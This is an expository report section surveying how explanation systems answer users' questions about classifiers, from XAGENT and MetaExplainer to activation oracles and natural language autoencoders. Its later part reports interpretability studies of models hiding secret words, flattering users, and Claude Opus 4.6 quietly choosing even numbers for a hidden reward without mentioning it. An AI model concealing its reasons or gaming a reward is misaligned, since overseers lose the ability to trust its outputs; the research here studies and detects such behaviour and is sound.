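A system with a template for each of the original questions would have answered fewer than 124 questions, because a category could cover a question that was not among its examples, such as how large the training sample was. The questions are also second-hand. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) notes that the interviews drew on practitioners' past experience, not on anyone's direct use of a system.

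### Where 73 answers would come from

The finished bank has 73 questions. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2022), in *From Black Boxes to Conversations*, the article that describes XAGENT, worked out what a system would need in order to answer each one. Their table gives these totals:

| Source of the answer | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Records about the data or the classifier | 23 | What is the source of the data? |
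| A run of the classifier on another input | 3 | What would the system predict if this feature changed? |
| Further tests, or other people's results | 12 | How will the system improve over time? |
| Outside knowledge, or details of the product | 4 | What does this technical term mean? |
| An explanation method | 19 | Why is this instance predicted P instead of Q? |
| No method that met their criteria | 12 | Why use this rule? |

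Only about a quarter of the questions lead to an explanation method. For those, XAGENT uses SHAP to score features, searches for small changes that alter the label, or uses Anchors to look for conditions that are enough to keep the label the same.

To recognise different wordings, Nguyen and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 write 310 paraphrases. Seven people rated how close each was to the original, and the researchers added the close ones to the bank. A small neural network trained on the expanded bank matched 72% of test questions to the right entry, or 85% when the test included only questions that call for an explanation method. Without the paraphrases, it matched 55% and 67%. Every test question was a version of one already in the bank, so these scores don't measure how often users would ask something that isn't there.

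XAGENT's answer templates can also imply more than the search found. In one dialogue, a user asks why the classifier predicts an income of at most $50,000, rather than a higher income, for a 39-year-old. XAGENT replies that the prediction would change if the person were "at least 66.3" and self-employed. The search had found one altered profile with that age, but had not established that every higher age would work or that every lower one would fail.

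### What people would ask a robot

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, went directly to potential users. They showed 100 people short videos of robots doing housework and written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. For each scene, people wrote four questions they would want the robot to be able to answer and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. After removing commands and unclear entries, the researchers had 1,893 questions, which they sorted into 12 categories:

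| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the task | 21.4% | What kind of ingredients did you put in the salad? |
| Abilities | 12.6% | Can you do that faster? |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat? |
| Why | 9.8% | Why did you put the eggs in the fridge? |
| State of the surroundings | 8.1% | Did the dishes look rinsed? |
| How the robot knew | 6.4% | How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes? |
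| Potential problems | 6.1% | What happens if you drop a piece of clothing? |
| Five other categories | 25.1% | How long did it take you to tidy the room? |

People rated questions about potential problems most important, at an average of 4.01, although these were the fourth least common category. Why-questions ranked second from last in importance, at 3.58. The difference between the two is statistically significant but modest, and no category averaged below 3.5. Questions about how the robot knew something also rated highly. These are the closest to this report's subject, because a robot that separates clean dishes from dirty ones is using a classifier.

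The share of each question type depends on what people had already seen. Questions about the details of the task made up 36% of those asked about written reports but only 16% of those asked about videos, which had shown the details. The study also required four questions for every scene, so people may have asked some that they would never bother to ask at home.

The belief-tracing robot accepts four kinds of request. On a generous reading, these correspond to the categories for task details, why, how the robot knew and how it decided, which together make up 43% of the questions. None of the four covers questions about potential problems.

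### A vocabulary for kinds of explanation

More templates would cover more of these questions, but a designer would still have to decide what sort of answer each question needs. The Explanation Ontology is a controlled vocabulary for that decision. In computing, an ontology is a formal list of classes and the relations between them, which a program can query. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) defined nine kinds of explanation, each with a typical question and a list of what a system needs to provide it. The project's online catalogue, *Explanation Types*, now covers fifteen.

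For example, a case-based explanation answers "To what other situations has this recommendation been applied?" and requires at least one similar earlier case. A scientific explanation answers "What studies have backed this recommendation?" and requires research evidence. If a hospital's system has no access to studies, its designers can see from the ontology that it can't give scientific explanations, however well it parses the question.

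A doctor might ask, "Why Drug B over Drug A?" This calls for a contrastive explanation, which requires two possible recommendations and the facts behind each. In the published example, the guidelines prefer Drug B, and Drug A is not sufficient for a patient with high blood sugar. The ontology labels the first statement a "fact" and the second a "foil". But it defines a foil as the facts that *would have led* to the other recommendation, whereas high blood sugar ruled Drug A out. Miller used the same word for the alternative outcome itself. A program that filled a "foil" slot according to the ontology's definition would look for evidence in favour of Drug A and omit the patient's blood sugar from its answer.

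The ontology doesn't generate answers. In sessions with diabetes specialists, Chari and colleagues found that more than half of the explanations needed were everyday or contextual ones, which draw on a doctor's experience or on the patient's wider circumstances. A classifier trained on a table of measurements may have no information about either.

### MetaExplainer

Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025), in *MetaExplainer*, used a language model to connect free questions to the ontology. Their system predicts diabetes and supports five of the fifteen kinds of explanation. One of their sample questions asks why a woman of 60 with a BMI of 28 is "more likely to have Diabetes". The system should handle it in three stages:

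| Stage | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Decompose | A language model classifies the question as contrastive and extracts the age and BMI |
| Delegate | The ontology links contrastive explanations to SHAP, which scores the features |
| Synthesise | Another language model puts the scores into words, following a template for that kind of explanation |

The first stage often failed. The language model, a version of Llama 3, identified the right kind of explanation for 27 of 53 test questions. It recognised 11 of the 12 questions that asked for a general rationale, but only one of the 14 case-based questions and none of the five contrastive ones. About 30% of its translations of the questions into logical conditions were exactly right. Chari and colleagues ran these experiments in 2024 with a small model and 170 training examples, and a current model would very likely do much better.

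The sentences that users read were 25% faithful to the results behind them. The "70% faithfulness in model explanations" reported in the abstract refers to the SHAP scores, yet the article describes the explanations as accurate. A template that copied the scores into a sentence would have avoided most of this loss of faithfulness.

Twenty students and researchers rated the system. Over 90% of their ratings of individual explanations were favourable, but Chari and colleagues counted "neutral" as favourable. Even by that count, only a third were confident in the system, and a third liked using it to make decisions.

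### Six ways a question can fail

A system can fail to answer because it has no suitable template or because it lacks the necessary knowledge. Adding templates fixes only the first problem.

XAGENT does not recognise "job" in the question "How could I change only my job to get a higher prediction?" because users must name features exactly as the data does, in this case "occupation". A list of synonyms would fix this, but it would not help with "Is m1 poisonous because its cap is brown?", since the mushroom classifier does not receive cap colour. The system could still give a useful reply with a template such as "The classifier does not use [word]", because a feature that the rules never receive can't have affected the label.

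In MetaExplainer's question about the 60-year-old woman, "more likely" to have diabetes has an unstated contrast, which could be a younger woman, a thinner one, or the average patient. SHAP scores start from the average prediction, so they implicitly compare her with the average patient. In Wachowiak and colleagues' collection, 72% of why-questions leave the contrast unstated. They suggest that a robot asked why it chose an orange could infer the contrast from the other fruit on the table. A classifier's designers can add a template for asking which comparison the person means.

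Each contrast needs its own query. The question bank includes "Why are instances A and B given different predictions?", and XAGENT answers it by searching for changes that would alter a prediction. Suppose A and B each have two credit cards, and a lender refuses A but approves B. The search might find that a third card would get A approved. This doesn't explain the difference, because B was approved with two. A better query would consider only the features on which A and B differ.

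A question can presuppose a prediction that the classifier never made. This may have happened in MetaExplainer's main worked example, which asks why the classifier predicts diabetes for a 55-year-old man with a BMI of 18. The answer lists two rules fitted to imitate the classifier. One predicts diabetes for a BMI above 37.05, and the other predicts *no* diabetes for a BMI of 32.25 or less, which includes this man. Either the classifier never predicted diabetes for him or the rules are wrong about him, and the answer mentions neither possibility. The system needs no further knowledge to catch a false presupposition. It can run the classifier, compare the label with the one in the question, and use a template to correct the user if the labels differ.

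The same man could ask another question from the bank, "How much data like this is the system trained on?" The answer is none, because every patient in the data is a woman. The classifier's weights contain no such statement, but if someone records it in a data sheet, a standard document about where a dataset came from and whom it covers, a template can retrieve it. Before a template can answer questions about purpose, such as whether the system is good enough for a particular job, the designers also need to know what the job is and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

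Adding more templates doesn't help answer "Why use this rule?" Of the 12 questions for which XAGENT has no suitable method, seven don't have a partial method either, and six of those seven ask why the system uses, or doesn't use, some piece of data, feature or rule. Clancey and Swartout found the same gap in medical programs four decades earlier. To fill this gap, someone has to record the reasons for a rule when they write it.

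Finally, a follow-up question may make no sense by itself. For example, a robot reports that it mopped the kitchen floor, and its owner asks, "What about the bathroom floors?" XAGENT would have to treat this as a complete question, because its designers left out the component that keeps track of a conversation. SimXAI keeps the context by passing earlier turns to its language model. However, context only helps a system interpret the follow-up. If the owner next asks why bathroom floors matter less than kitchen floors, the robot may have no recorded reason to give, even if it interprets the question correctly.

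### Conclusions that an explanation doesn't support

In all six cases, the user asks the system a question, so the system has a chance to detect the problem. It has no such chance when people answer their own questions from an explanation already on the screen. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a classifier that scores applications for a higher credit limit. Each person saw three explanations of one applicant's score: a list of how much each feature contributed, a set of changes that would raise the score, and curves showing how the score would vary if one feature changed and the others stayed fixed.

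People mostly read these explanations correctly when the answer was there, but tended to infer one when it wasn't. All nine used the steepness or shape of the curves to judge which features had mattered most, although the curves only show what the output would be at other feature values. Seven assumed that the features in the suggested changes were the most important. Four took a negative contribution to mean that the feature's value should go up.

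The SHAP scores for mushroom m1 can lead to the same mistake. Only the mushroom's smell prevents the classifier from labelling it "edible", but white gills have the highest score for "poisonous", so someone might conclude that different gills would change the label.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because people can't tell what they do and don't imply without knowing hidden details of the method. Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably help, and some people used one to confirm what they had misread in another. A chat program that fetched the right explanation for each question didn't reliably help either, because it never explained what was wrong with people's original reading.

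Explanation Navigator adds that step. Its designers wrote an entry for each explanation method that describes its purpose, how it works and what it can't show. When a user types a question, the system does the following:

1. A language model identifies what the user wants to know.
2. It compares this with the entry for the explanation on the screen.
3. If the two don't match, it tells the user why this explanation can't answer the question.
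4. It chooses a method that can, ordinary code runs that method on the classifier, and the system shows the result.

In an online experiment, 316 people studied either feature contributions or curves. One group had only the explanation, the second had a chat that stopped after step 3, and the third had the full system. Everyone then answered, without the chat, ten questions about new applicants. The explanation did not contain the answers to six of the questions, and the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation".

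| | Explanation only | Chat states the limit | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions: recognised unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves: recognised unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Contributions: answered the other questions correctly | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

The last row rules out the possibility that the chat merely taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often, because they would then have done worse on the questions that had answers. The comparison between the two chats is also convincing because both groups spent about the same time on the study.

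No group in the online experiment received the right explanation without the statement about limits, so the evidence that people need both comes partly from nine interviews. The system's knowledge base includes misreadings from those interviews, and the final test covered the same kinds of question. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the system would correct a misreading that nobody had foreseen.

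A language model classified 77.5% of what people typed in the chat logs as going beyond the explanation they were shown. Participants had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants, which probably raised the figure, but it is still a strong argument against showing people only a single explanation.

### Menus and open conversation

Supporters of fixed lists mostly want to limit what a system may compute. Xuan and colleagues let a language model interpret questions but give it a fixed set of explanation methods, so that it has less opportunity to invent an explanation. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without access to a robot's records may make up an answer. Nguyen and colleagues favored matching questions to a list because it needs little training data, and nobody had a large collection of conversations about classifiers.

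Showing users a list of questions also helps because people don't always know what they can ask. Liao and colleagues' interviews produced only three "what if" questions, but when the designers saw that category on a card, several thought of uses for it. One imagined supply-chain managers trying different scenarios and comparing the costs.

The case for open conversation is that nobody can list every question in advance. Liao and colleagues found that what people want to know depends on their role, their expertise, the decision they face and how long they have used the system. Answers also prompt new questions. A designer of a sales tool described an explanation that gave a garment's boot cut as the reason for a poor forecast, and immediately wanted to know whether a skinny cut would do better. Chari and colleagues object that TalkToModel can handle only the question types its designers' rules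 generate.

These positions are compatible because one concerns the operations and the other the words. Explanation Navigator already combines free questions with fixed methods. Its designers could also show a few suggested questions beside the text box. The robot study suggests including questions about what could go wrong, which people rated as the most important but wrote only about half as often as questions about the robot's abilities.

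## Free-form questions put to a network's activations

Explanation Navigator lets people ask anything, but it can answer only with a fixed set of explanation methods. Other researchers have dropped the fixed methods too, and train a second language model to take in a network's activations (the numbers its units produce as it processes an input) and answer questions about them in ordinary English. The questions need no controlled vocabulary, and the system never writes a query that a person could inspect.

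*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) named the task and trained a model for it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained similar models on more varied examples. Much of the work in 2026 is about whether the answers depend on the activations at all, since a capable language model can often produce a plausible reply without them.

### How the answering model learns

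Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has an activation, a list of thousands of numbers. To train a model to read these lists, Pan and colleagues needed examples with known answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes how they got them. A commercial language model writes a prompt that gives the target model, the one under study, some attribute. It also writes a question about the attribute and the answer. Running the target on the prompt supplies the activations. The result is a triple such as:

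```
activations:  recorded while the target follows an instruction
              to sound formal
question:     What is the assistant's tone?
answer:       Formal and professional
```

The answer comes from the instruction, so nobody had to find out how the target used it.

The answering model usually starts as a copy of the target. Pan and colleagues replace some of its own activations, near the bottom of the stack, with the recorded ones. Karvonen and colleagues add the recorded ones instead, at placeholder tokens in the prompt, and scale them first:

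```
h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖
```

Here h is the activation already at the placeholder, v is the recorded one, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. For example, if activations had two numbers instead of thousands, h = (3, 4) would have length 5. If v = (0, 20), the formula shrinks v to (0, 5) and adds it to h, giving h′ = (3, 9). This rescaling brings recorded activations from any layer to a comparable size.

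Training leaves the target alone and adjusts the answering model to minimise

```
L = − Σₜ log p(aₜ | question, activations, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)
```

where aₜ is the t-th token of the reference answer. L falls whenever the right words become more probable, by whatever route the answering model reaches them.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the answering model on about a million examples. Some are questions about instructions, like the one above. Others are yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. About 600,000 ask for the tokens just before or after the place the activations came from. Any text can supply these, but they also train the answering model to reconstruct the text around an activation, which makes its other answers harder to interpret.

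### Why is this review positive?

Suppose someone asks a language model to label an invented film review, "Slow start, but the ending is wonderful", and it replies "positive". For this purpose the language model is a classifier. A program records its activations at three tokens in layer 18 and inserts them at the question marks in a prompt like this:

```
Layer 18: ? ? ?  Is this a positive sentiment?
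```

The activation oracle, as Karvonen and colleagues call the answering model, should reply "Yes", and anyone can check that. The person then asks, "Why did the model label this review positive?", and the oracle replies, "Because the reviewer praises the ending." That reply could have come about in several ways:

| Source of the reply | What the reply is worth |
|---|---|
| The activations show that the ending decided the label | It gives the classifier's reason |
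| The activations contain the praise, but the classifier didn't use it | It describes something the classifier encoded |
| The oracle reconstructed the review from the activations and judged it afresh | It gives the oracle's own opinion of the review |
| The oracle relied on what film reviews usually praise | It is a guess |

The sentence is the same in all four cases. The training examples don't help distinguish the cases, because they teach the oracle to report what a text contains or what instructions the target has, not which part of a text produced a label.

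A person can test the oracle's reply by deleting the words about the ending and running the classifier again. If the label changes to "negative", the ending made a difference. This is an ordinary counterfactual test of a hypothesis the oracle supplied, and it would work equally well if the person had thought of the ending unaided.

### Secrets with an answer key

Researchers can score an oracle exactly when they have put a fact into the target themselves. In one test, they fine-tune a model to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. In another, the target follows an encoded instruction that it never reveals. A third uses invented people, whose favourite food, sport and so on the target learns from made-up biographies. The oracle then receives activations from a text that mentions only the person's name. Karvonen and colleagues report:

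| Hidden fact | Activation oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method that used activations |
| Encoded instruction | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method that used activations |
| Invented people, open models | about 14% | about 5% for a model with no oracle training |

The oracle had no training on the fine-tuned targets, and the secret word was not in the input, so the first result is good evidence that some answers come from the activations. Still, about four in five answers in that result were wrong. On one of the three secret-keeping tests (the third concerned the user's gender), the oracle did worse than a method that ignores activations and has the target continue a message that begins "The secret is".

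Why-questions have no answer key. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda asked an oracle why a language model solving a problem step by step was about to write "Wait" and change course. They graded about 10% of the answers as both correct and specific. After they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained, roughly 100 out of 2,300. Even for those, "correct" means that the reason fitted the written reasoning, because nobody has a separate record of what caused the change.

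### Answers without the activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual benchmarks can be solved without activations. In these benchmarks, the target reads a text that mentions, for example, the United States, and the answering model has to name the currency. A model trained by Pan and colleagues' method averaged 64% over six kinds of fact. An ordinary copy of the same language model, given the text but no activations, also averaged 64%. With a second language model, the ordinary copy scored higher than the trained one, 68% to 61%.

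Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and gave its reconstructions to an ordinary language model. This method, called text inversion, matched or beat the trained answering model on four of the six kinds of fact. It uses the activations only to recover the input, which the person asking already has.

Li and colleagues invented the test with made-up people, which Karvonen and colleagues later adapted, to separate the answering model's knowledge from the target's. When the people's favourites fitted stereotypes about their names, the answering model got up to 72% right on a single attribute. When Li and colleagues shuffled the favourites and retrained the target, the answering model got no more than 8% right, and its answers fitted the stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. It got none right when the names and favourites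 were entirely made up.

They also reversed the test by teaching the answering model facts about people the target had never encountered. A faithful answer would have been that the target had no information about them, but the answering model gave the facts from its own training 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, which would also be unfaithful to the target.

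The scores may be low partly because the facts are hard for any method to extract. Karvonen and colleagues point out that even simple classifiers trained directly on the activations reached only 25% on a related set of invented people. Their own method scored 14% on shuffled favourites, which suggests that broader training helps a little.

The simplest control is to leave the activations out. Jakkli and colleagues did this with Qwen3, a Chinese model that withholds facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. They asked an oracle whether the model was hiding something, and the oracle revealed censored information more readily without the activations than with them. The oracle is a copy of Qwen3, so it already has the same facts, and its extra training seems to have weakened the censorship. A reply of "Yes, it is hiding information about Tiananmen" is therefore no evidence that the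 oracle found this in the activations.

### The same words in different contexts

A stricter control keeps the words fixed and changes the text before them. Jakkli and colleagues gave a model problems in complete and incomplete versions, for example with and without the dimensions of a swimming pool. They selected 54 neutral phrases that appeared in the model's reasoning about both versions, such as "That means we only need to". The activations for the same phrase can differ between versions. When asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never named the missing fact, and it reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems.

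This result damages the case for questions of that kind, but if the target also failed to detect the gap, its activations may have contained no trace of it.

The same control can also support the method. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied a related answering model to three copies of one language model, each fine-tuned with a different secret word. All three copies read the same text, but the answers about them differed. Neither text inversion nor general knowledge can explain the differences, so the answers must have depended on the activations.

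Each question therefore has to be tested separately to see whether the answer depends on the activations. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) included a same-words test in a benchmark of 11 tasks and tried to improve the training. They argue that LatentQA's questions encourage guessing because the activations often don't contain the answer. To write replacement questions, a language model splits a target model's written reasoning in two and asks about the second part, choosing questions that the words of the first part don't answer but the activations from that part might. With this and other changes, the oracle's overall score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, and it did noticeably better on the same-words test.

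Bauer and colleagues also dispute some of the earlier failures. When they asked Karvonen and colleagues' original oracle whether a model was flattering its user, only 50% of its answers were correct, which they attribute to a tendency to answer "No" whatever the question. But the oracle usually assigned a higher probability to "Yes" when the model was flattering its user than when it wasn't. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, was 0.83. The oracle's probabilities can therefore be used to detect flattery, but someone who reads only its answers will still tend to see "No".

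They report a less encouraging result in a footnote. When they trained a model on the same task with the full preceding text in place of the activations, it did about as well as the oracle. They ran this only once, early on, and don't regard it as strong evidence. A later comparison in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) is consistent with it. An oracle averaged an AUC of 0.796 at detecting several kinds of misbehaviour, while a more capable language model that read only the transcripts averaged 0.828.

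### Confidence and silence

An oracle's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that asking an oracle to rate its own confidence gave no useful signal, but asking the same question twenty times and measuring agreement worked much better. In Bauer and colleagues' version, an oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the words on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3% but left an answer for fewer than one case in five.

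Checking whether an oracle's answers agree can't expose a mistake that it makes every time. When Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle for arithmetic results that the target had not yet written down, its answers included "10" and "12" for every problem, even one whose answer was −8369.

Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp got the best results by listing the possible answers in advance and having the oracle score each one. This brings back a controlled vocabulary, at least for the answers. The method works well for a classifier's labels, which form a fixed list, but nobody can list every possible reason for a label.

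A missing answer is also hard to interpret. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on targets that each had a secret word, expecting this to make them specialists. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle named the word 94% of the time, while an oracle trained on a target with the same secret word named it only 35% of the time. The word was still detectable inside the specialist oracle, which had learned not to output it. So a classifier may have encoded a feature even if the oracle doesn't mention it.

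### Descriptions that rebuild the activations

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for an answer key. One model turns an activation h into a description, and a second turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training pushes both towards a better match, measured as the share of variation that survives the round trip:

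```
FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)
```

h̄ is the average activation, so a description that conveyed nothing would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. Their models reached 0.6 to 0.8. A description can score that high and still include false details, though not if it ignores the activation. The descriptions made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which more training didn't reduce. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, later reduced the false claims but found that long training can make the descriptions worse for some kinds of audit.

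Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the round trip tests only whether a description is enough to identify an activation. "The one with the blue cap" can lead someone to the right mushroom even if its cap is purple, provided the others are all brown. Similarly, a description can identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does.

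Fraser-Taliente and colleagues address this for particular claims by editing a description and observing the effect. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number but could see from its instructions that a program would reward even ones. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at a single token. Odd numbers became much more common, and a random change of the same kind had less effect.

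This is the best evidence in any of these studies for an answer to a why-question. The description implied that the model chose an even number because of the reward, and changing that part changed the choice. For the film review, the equivalent would be to change "praises the ending" to "criticises the ending" and see whether the label became "negative". However, the method is not dependable, and it worked about half the time when the researchers used it to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". Each edit also tests only the claim it changes.

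Most evaluations don't test whether a claim about an activation describes what the model computes next, which is the subject of a why-question about a label. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) counts a claim as faithful if it is true of the activation and grounded in it, and explicitly leaves out whether it describes that later computation.

### Running the question again

If GLARE keeps a log of its SQL, anyone with the database can run a query again, get the same rows and count them by hand. They can also read the conditions and notice if the query left out a "not". The log shows what the answer was based on, but not whether the stored explanations are right about the classifier.

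To repeat an oracle's answer, the log would need to include much more information, including the exact versions of both models, the input, the layer and tokens, the wording of the question, and the random seed. A successful repeat would produce the same sentence, with no underlying rows to check. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles don't show the reasoning behind their answers. The work can also be difficult to reproduce. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and model, although Li and colleagues had managed to train their own version.

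Two designs make answers partly traceable again. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), one component reduces the activations to a short list of concepts without access to the question, and another answers the question from that list alone. An auditor could check whether a concept such as "ending" was on the list, but the second component could still add something it learned in training.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a system that first turns the activations back into readable text. A separate language model, which receives neither the activations nor the original input, then answers the question from this text. Anyone can check the answer against the text, as they could check one of GLARE's sentences against its rows. But this check is possible because the system relies entirely on text inversion, which limits the questions it can answer. It can answer questions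 about the film review's details and main ideas, which its tests cover, but the reconstructed review doesn't record why the classifier labelled it positive.
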